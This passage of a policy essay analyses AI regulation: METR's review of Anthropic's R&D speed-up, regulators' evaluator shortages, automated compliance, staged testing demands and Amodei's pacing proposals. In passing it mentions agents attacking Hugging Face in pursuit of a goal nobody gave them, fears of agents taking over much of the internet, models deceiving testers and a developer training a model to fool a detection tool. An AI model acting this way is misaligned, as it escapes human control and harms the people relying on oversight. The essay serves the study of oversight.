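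The problem with the next report, from August 2026, was subtler. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

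A reader of the public sentence could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3. The sentence gave a number and was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it would have scored well on most transparency scales. Only someone who had seen the private report could tell that the sentence understated how close the company thought it was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The distinction matters because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low, so that a company has time to prepare.

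METR published this review on 5 November alongside its own study of the acceleration, which it had worked on from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, and that Anthropic did not pay METR for it. METR examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

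Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the estimate depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
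| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other labs' models | 1.4 times |

The benchmark analyses use an index that combines results from many tests. At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. METR's confidence interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of models, so the real uncertainty is wider. The lower figure for all labs may mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complicated work.

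METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but considered that figure substantially uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A company writing about itself could easily have led with that estimate, but METR treated it as very loose evidence because someone who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing time, and may learn nothing from any of them.

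METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

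Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a lab speeds up its research would help competitors, and many people who worry about AI wouldn't want those competitors to go faster. But outsiders have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR made this easier by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it acknowledged that readers must still rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis without making any secrets public.

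METR's review also came late, published nearly four months after 15 July, the date of the models it covers. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven and a half months.

### Too many reports for the people who can read them

No one appears to have published a count of the people qualified to evaluate frontier models, and in November 2026 the European Commission was still working out what qualifications they should have. The teams inside labs are small. METR has six people at Anthropic and also works at OpenAI, and in February and March 2026 it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This gives METR a rare chance to compare labs, but any weakness in its methods could affect its findings about all of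 them.

The EU AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety in June. METR's autumn study took roughly 27.5 staff-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks) and addressed one question about one company. Suppose seven labs each send the AI Office four model reports a year, and each report covers the four risks that the Code of Practice requires them to consider. Checking every risk as thoroughly as METR checked this one would take

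7 × 4 × 4 × 27.5 = 3,080 staff-weeks

Forty people who each work 44 weeks a year can supply 1,760 person-weeks. They could check 57% of the material if they did nothing else, but they also have to write guidance, answer labs' questions and deal with incidents. The comparison is rough because METR was doing something new and routine checks should be faster, but a trial with novices could take much longer to check than a set of benchmark scores.

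An office that receives more reports than it can examine will probably start by checking that each one arrived on time and covers every heading. Labs soon learn what the office checks. If a lab spends three months on a careful evaluation and the office asks only about a missing date, the lab's managers will find it hard to justify spending three months on the next one. The staff who write the reports may instead get better at meeting the formal requirements.

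In the calculation above, the chance of exposing an empty document is the share of reports the office examines properly times its chance of finding the fault in a report it examines. An office that finds half of the faults must examine 40% of reports to reach the 20% chance at which a real test becomes worthwhile. If it can examine only 10%, the chance of exposure is 5%, and the penalty would have to rise from 40 units to 160. Detection rates can be low in practice. When a New York City department reviewed hiring audits, it found at most 6% as many problems as state auditors found in the same companies.

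Regulators with few evaluators would therefore do better to examine a few reports thoroughly than to skim them all. Labs shouldn't be able to predict which reports will be chosen. Regulators could also ask for fewer reports. One evaluation with its transcripts and code may be more useful than ten summaries, and it gives the lab less to write.

More staff wouldn't solve everything, because the methods are immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more mature science than exists. She points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could prove false. A lab may report good results on alignment benchmarks because its training taught the model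 to do well on them. Unlike an accountant, who can check a company's books against agreed rules, an evaluator often has to decide on the rules while checking.

### When AI writes the report

AI may soon do much of the reporting. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that future systems will carry out many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. These include running evaluations, compiling the results into transparency reports, monitoring for safety incidents and reporting them to regulators. The two lawyers usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, but both think automation could make the choice easier by lowering the cost of regulation. They also propose laws that take effect only once AI can do most compliance work.

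Automated reporting would give a lab's evaluators more time for research. The lab in the earlier example had 100 staff-weeks a quarter, spent 40 of them on reporting, and needed four quarters to build the capacity that a new demand required. If AI did 75% of the reporting, the lab would have 90 staff-weeks a quarter for building instead of 60 and would finish in about 2.7 quarters.

Automating reports saves less time if people learn from writing them, as Karnofsky did when he worked on Anthropic's safeguards report. If half of the reporting work also builds capacity, the lab needs only three quarters without automation and about 2.5 quarters with it. Staff who no longer have to argue that a defence works may also be slower to notice its failures.

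Automation also changes the incentive to cheat. If AI makes the empty document free, a lab saves money by skipping the real test whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%, up from 20%. If AI also halves the cost of the real test to 5 units, that threshold falls to 12.5%. The incentive therefore depends on which task AI makes cheaper. AI can run question sets and sort through thousands of transcripts, and labs already use it this way, but it can't replace the novices in a six-week laboratory trial. For such trials, AI makes the description much cheaper but barely lowers the cost of the test.

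Existing compliance tools can produce reports that look useful but establish little. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, which are supposed to tell developers which parts of the AI Act apply to them. The researchers entered six invented cases, including a program that screens job applicants, a spam filter and a general-purpose model, into eight of the tools and collected the resulting 48 reports.

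The reports usually gave a level of risk and listed some legal duties. Many did not establish whether the user was the system's provider or only deployed it, or which system the report covered, although the duties depend on both. Their advice on next steps often restated the law instead of specifying who should do what. The reports covered risk classification better than duties such as data governance and cybersecurity, which require technical work. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on such tools could create a "false sense of compliance".

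These findings are only indirect evidence about frontier labs, because the eight tools used fixed rules, not AI, and their main users are small companies and individual developers without lawyers. A modern language model would probably write a clearer and more specific report than any of them. But a model working only from a questionnaire would, like several of the tools, have no way to check whether the user's answers were true. If a developer wrongly answered that a system had passed a security test, the report would repeat the error, and better writing would only make it more convincing.

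O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that properly using AI for compliance could itself count as evidence that a company has complied. This could work if the system records every test it runs and the company can't edit the records. Without such records, using AI for compliance could become merely symbolic, like many of the complaints procedures in Edelman's research.

Labs also use AI to review their own safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the one METR examined, has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in its misalignment chapter. Claude may catch gaps and contradictions that tired authors miss. But it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer on this subject, because the question is whether Anthropic's models can be trusted, and Claude is one of them.

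O'Keefe and Frazier want regulators to automate their own work too. An AI system could compare every transcript a lab submits with the scores in its report, rerun tests when it has access to the code and the model, and pass the oddest cases to human experts. This could let an office examine a larger share of reports for far less money than hiring more staff would. The office would still need people who can recognise a bad test, and it should avoid relying on a model made by the lab it is checking. Bot Mutiny reports that even METR did much of its data analysis at Anthropic with free computing from the company.

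## Ways to stage demands, and the case against waiting

Staging a demand means splitting it into steps and tying each step to a date or an event. Regulators and labs both have reason to do this, because a regulator with 40 reviewers can't check everything at once and a lab with three evaluators can't build everything at once. The choice of that date or event determines who can speed up or delay the next step.

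| Approach | What triggers the next step | What labs do first | What labs do later | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, then rules | The regulator learns which practices work | Follow a general duty under close supervision | Follow exact rules | The rules never come, or they copy what labs already do |
| Small steps on a known problem | The result of the last attempt | Try one cheap fix and measure it | Keep it, change it or spread it | Labs pick easy problems, and some mistakes are irreversible |
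| Capability trigger | A test shows that a model can do something dangerous | Test for the ability | Add safeguards, or stop | A weak test finds nothing |
| Automatability trigger | AI can do the compliance work cheaply | Nothing | Meet the full duty | The danger arrives before the tool |

### Starting with principles or with a small problem

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to keep AI systems safe and secure, and add more specific rules later, such as a set protocol for testing dangerous abilities. They reason that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that labs are best placed to invent better ones.

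The proposal depends heavily on the regulator, which must supervise from the start how labs apply the principles and urgently build its own expertise. For example, the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 2026, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two labs could apply that definition to the same model and reach opposite answers. An expert regulator could compare their reasoning for a year and then write down a method. A weak one would probably accept both answers, and the labs' own readings would gradually become the standard, as employers' readings of discrimination law did.

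*Building State Capability*, the book that describes premature load bearing, also proposes a remedy, problem-driven iterative adaptation. Staff start from a problem they recognise, trace its causes, and pick a cause they have the authority and ability to tackle. They try something small, review the result within weeks, adjust and try again. Only solutions that work spread to the rest of the organisation.

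Suppose a lab's biological test results keep arriving after managers have decided to release a model. Staff ask why and find that testers get the model only a week before launch. They ask why again and find that nobody has reserved computing time for them earlier. For the next release, the lab gives testers an unfinished version four weeks before launch and counts how many tests finish in time. A funder or regulator could ask a lab to report one such problem each quarter, along with what it tried and what happened. Even a new lab could do this, and it would learn from it.

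But a lab left to choose its own problems may choose comfortable ones, and Karnofsky's rule about achievable goals has the same weakness. The method also depends on frequent failures that do little harm. A lab can learn by trial and error how to schedule its tests, but not whether a released model will help someone start an epidemic.

### Duties that begin when a model becomes dangerous

A capability trigger lets labs put off the expense of safeguards until a model needs them. Anthropic's scaling policy worked this way, and the leaders of two labs now want governments to adopt the idea. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman each proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers shouldn't pass certain thresholds without matching safeguards.

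Proposals differ on what should happen after the trigger. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that a developer pause some of its research when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers would then hear of the discovery and pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require much less. According to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, the bill defines frontier models by their abilities and would give the federal government access to them, but it would not require approval before release or oblige a company to fix what the testers found.

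Whether a capability trigger works depends on how well the lab tests its model. Suppose a duty applies when novices succeed at a task at least twice as often with a model as without it, and 20% succeed without it. A skilled testing team gets the success rate up to 45% with the model, while an inexperienced team gets only 30% with the same model. The duty doesn't apply to the lab with the inexperienced team, so the trigger rewards that lab for its lack of capacity. Safeguards can also take a long time to build. Anthropic's jailbreak defences arrived twenty months after the policy that called for them, so a duty that starts when a model crosses the threshold may start more than a year too late.

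Legislators can avoid some of this by using a cruder trigger for the duty to test, such as developer size, which the FRONTIER Act uses. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, any developer above a certain amount of training compute would have to publish information and report incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. Very large ones, roughly five companies, would have to retain a licensed outside verifier to assess them continually. Size is a rough guide to danger, but a lab can't reduce its compute spending by testing badly.

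### Duties that wait for automation

O'Keefe and Frazier would tie the start of some laws to the cost of complying with them, using what they call an automatability trigger. Their example, which uses placeholder numbers, is an imaginary law that fines anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of harmless models and missing no more than 1% of dangerous ones.

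The trigger would cap costs for small companies and give software firms a reason to build the tool. But the tool's error rates would be very hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of dangerous models, an official would have to see it identify 299 of them in a row (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). Nobody has 299 models known to make pathogens easier to engineer, and building them for a test would be reckless. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, since the clause leaves the decision to "reasonable discretion", but then the 1% limit would mean little.

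O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous ability may arrive before the tool that detects it. They also note that a malicious developer could train a model against the tool until the tool's results confirmed that the model could engineer pathogens. An automatability trigger is therefore much better suited to routine filing and monitoring, where a late start does limited harm, than to tests for catastrophic risk.

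### An illustrative schedule for biological testing

A legislator can combine these approaches. The following schedule is an invented illustration for a single demand, independent testing for biological risk.

| Month | The lab | The government |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names a responsible team, its budget and a manager who can delay a release | Starts funding outside evaluators |
| 6 | Publishes its methods, including the result that would change a release decision | Compares the labs' methods and picks one test from each lab |
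| 12 | Gives an outside team the model, code and records it needs to repeat that test | Publishes how closely the two sets of results agree |
| 18 | Must meet a binding standard before releasing a covered model | Enforces the standard |

The schedule begins with money and authority because a lab can commit them quickly and can do little testing without them. At month 6 the lab publishes only its methods, so nobody judges a new team on its first results. The lab can give the government, in confidence, the details that would help an attacker.

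Having an outside team repeat the test is the first step that a lab can't pass through good writing alone. Suppose the lab reported that 35% of novices completed a task with the model and 20% without it. If the outside team gets 34% and 21%, the method is probably sound. If it gets 50% and 20%, the lab may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, and both teams should find out why their results differ before anyone turns the test into a standard.

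Whether a lab could meet these dates depends on where it starts. The hypothetical lab in the earlier example needed four quarters to build what a demand required, so it would only just be ready at month 12. A lab with no evaluators would probably be late.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a faster schedule in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations for governments published that June. Large developers would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months after a law is enacted. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and publish a review of the report. A government agency could act if the evaluator had too little time or access. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist, and suggests that governments could begin with lighter enforcement and revisit that approach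 as evaluators and models improve.

The framework also shows how a quick demand can repeat an old mistake. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows SB 53's, including the gap that kept California from demanding a report on the Hugging Face attack a month later.

Some findings would justify bringing the later steps forward. If a trial showed that a model already on sale gave novices substantial help with a dangerous task, waiting for month 18 would be hard to defend. The government could also move faster if outside teams repeated the first few tests without trouble, because the methods would be ready sooner than expected.

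A delay should rest on evidence that outsiders can check. One good reason for delay is that two competent teams ran the same test on the same model and got very different results, because a standard built on that test would be arbitrary. A long queue for evaluators is also a good reason, provided the lab joined it early. A lab's own statement that it isn't ready is a poor reason, but the figures from month 0 could help outsiders judge it. For example, a lab that hired nobody for a year has a weak claim to more time.

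### Amodei's case for moving from transparency to testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework, Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee AI that helped people make biological weapons or acted dangerously on its own. But nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, or how to test for them or reduce them. A detailed law might have missed the main dangers and created pointless work. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as SB 53, which would produce evidence for better-targeted rules. Carnegie's evidence dilemma leads to much the same conclusion.

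He supports this with Anthropic's experience of its own policy. He writes that when the company gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, a very likely outcome was that items of little importance would take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the largest risks weren't on the list. The 95% figure seems to be an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits Karnofsky's account of the security work.

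By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. His main evidence was Mythos Preview, whose ability to find security flaws showed that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He wants qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

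This is a reasonable argument for changing course, though the danger had changed more than the science of testing. In 2024 Amodei cited the immaturity of evaluations as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively. Two years later, his company still described the field as young but wanted to make testing compulsory. Evidently an immature method can be good enough to require once the threat is serious, which leaves open whether legislators could have required a modest version earlier.

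On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI abilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

The essay has three steps, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which is to give outside evaluators employee-like access. METR received that access a month later. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would need other companies to take part and democratic governments to help. The third, an agreement that includes authoritarian governments, would be harder still. Amodei said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

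*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development in general. Anthropic itself also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will also try waiting 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to research how to make later models more capable.

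The promise most relevant to capacity is a less prominent one. Deutscher reports that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. In a year, outsiders could check that figure and ask how many of the engineers had stayed.

Amodei has a large commercial interest in this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic filed a draft for its stock market listing in early June. Its shares began trading less than two weeks before the November essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down, and compulsory testing would cost a company that already pays for extensive testing less than it would cost a newcomer.

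The proposals could hurt Anthropic too. A government with the power to block dangerous models would probably use it first on the most capable ones, and losing six weeks matters when, as Amodei says, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. His stake in the outcome doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a reason to check them closely, particularly the thresholds and the choice of evaluators.

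### The case against gradual demands

Gradual demands may be too slow. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A law passed in January 2027 with the 18-month schedule above would not impose its standard until July 2028, so labs would spend the most dangerous period publishing methods and repeating each other's tests.

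The objection doesn't depend on the forecast, which could be wrong. At the rate of improvement that METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months bring as much progress as three years used to. A schedule that seemed prudent when legislators drafted it could be badly out of date by the third step.

Labs also gain from delay. Until a standard becomes binding, a lab can sell models it might otherwise have to hold back. Its lobbyists can also try to postpone each future deadline, as companies found when the EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. And a lab can easily say it needs more time to build capacity, which is hard to refute even when a smaller rival has already complied, as Honda had with the 1975 emission limits.

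Real safety work can serve the same purpose. In 2003, the legal scholar Tim Wu described how companies use computer code to reduce the burden of laws on them, sometimes by avoiding an existing law. Yew and Judge (2025) build on this idea in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, arguing that technology can also influence laws that haven't been written yet. When a company presents its evaluations as a rigorous but very young science, it becomes the technical authority, and voluntary commitments look more sensible than binding rules. They quote Amodei's 2024 comments on SB 1047 and a 2023 submission in which OpenAI urged governments to help "nascent" evaluation practices mature.

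Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations are useless or that companies are insincere. That makes their argument more troubling for anyone who wants labs to build capacity, because an excellent evaluation team could be the reason legislators leave a lab alone. Their quotations show what companies argued, but not how much those arguments changed any law.

Critics of gradual demands can also argue that they assume mistakes will be recoverable. A country that reforms its customs office badly can try again. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's standard, one of the higher ones in the industry, "woefully inadequate". If he is right, helping other labs reach that standard over 18 months would leave everyone unsafe.

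For these reasons, some advocates want compulsory outside audits now, before any model is released, with the power to stop one that fails. But auditors are hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal law, under which an evaluator couldn't block a release, and found that most of what the system would need to work, including the assessor organisations, had yet to be built. Requiring audits immediately for every model and every risk could create the same queue that held up safe medical devices, or lead auditors to approve whatever they receive.

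### Demands to stop and demands to build

A demand with a short deadline can be small. A government could give a lab 60 days to let a named outside team test its newest model for one biological threat, for 20 working days, at public expense. The lab would need to provide access, computing time and a few engineers to answer questions. It would not need to invent a method or set up a new department, and anyone could tell whether it had complied. Asking the same lab to "manage biological risk" within 60 days would mostly produce a document.

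Demands to stop something also need less capacity than demands to build something. OpenAI could halt its training within days in September 2026, but it took until November to announce a system that could reliably stop any job. Finding out whether a model is deceiving its testers is a research problem, and setting a deadline can't guarantee a solution. So a regulator can reasonably ask a lab to hold back a release tomorrow even if the lab has no evaluation team. The lab could use its lack of capacity as an excuse for missing a deadline to build something, but that lack is a reason to limit its releases.

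This answers part of the objection about speed. Under the biological testing schedule, the law could require strict filters from month 0 on any model that the lab hasn't adequately tested, or forbid its release if the lab has no such filters. The public would have some protection during the 18 months, and the lab would have time to build the ability to show that a particular limit was unnecessary.

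A limit on release doesn't fully answer the case against waiting, because the forecasts for 2027 concern AI that does research inside a lab, and such a limit doesn't cover a model the lab never releases. A limit on internal use, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, would address that danger more directly, but outsiders can't see whether a company obeys it unless they work inside the lab.

Stopping is also expensive, though technically easy, so a lab may resist a two-month hold on its best model much more strongly than a duty to hire twenty evaluators. A hold by itself also doesn't make the model safer. Amodei writes that he saw little sense in the pauses people proposed in 2023, because it wasn't clear what labs would do with the extra time. He thinks current models give researchers plenty to study, but a lab still needs researchers and computing time to study them.

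The condition for ending a hold could help with that. If a lab may release its model once an outside team has successfully repeated its safety tests, the managers who most want the release have a reason to pay for good testers. They also have a reason to pressure the outside team, so the government, not the lab, should choose and pay that team.
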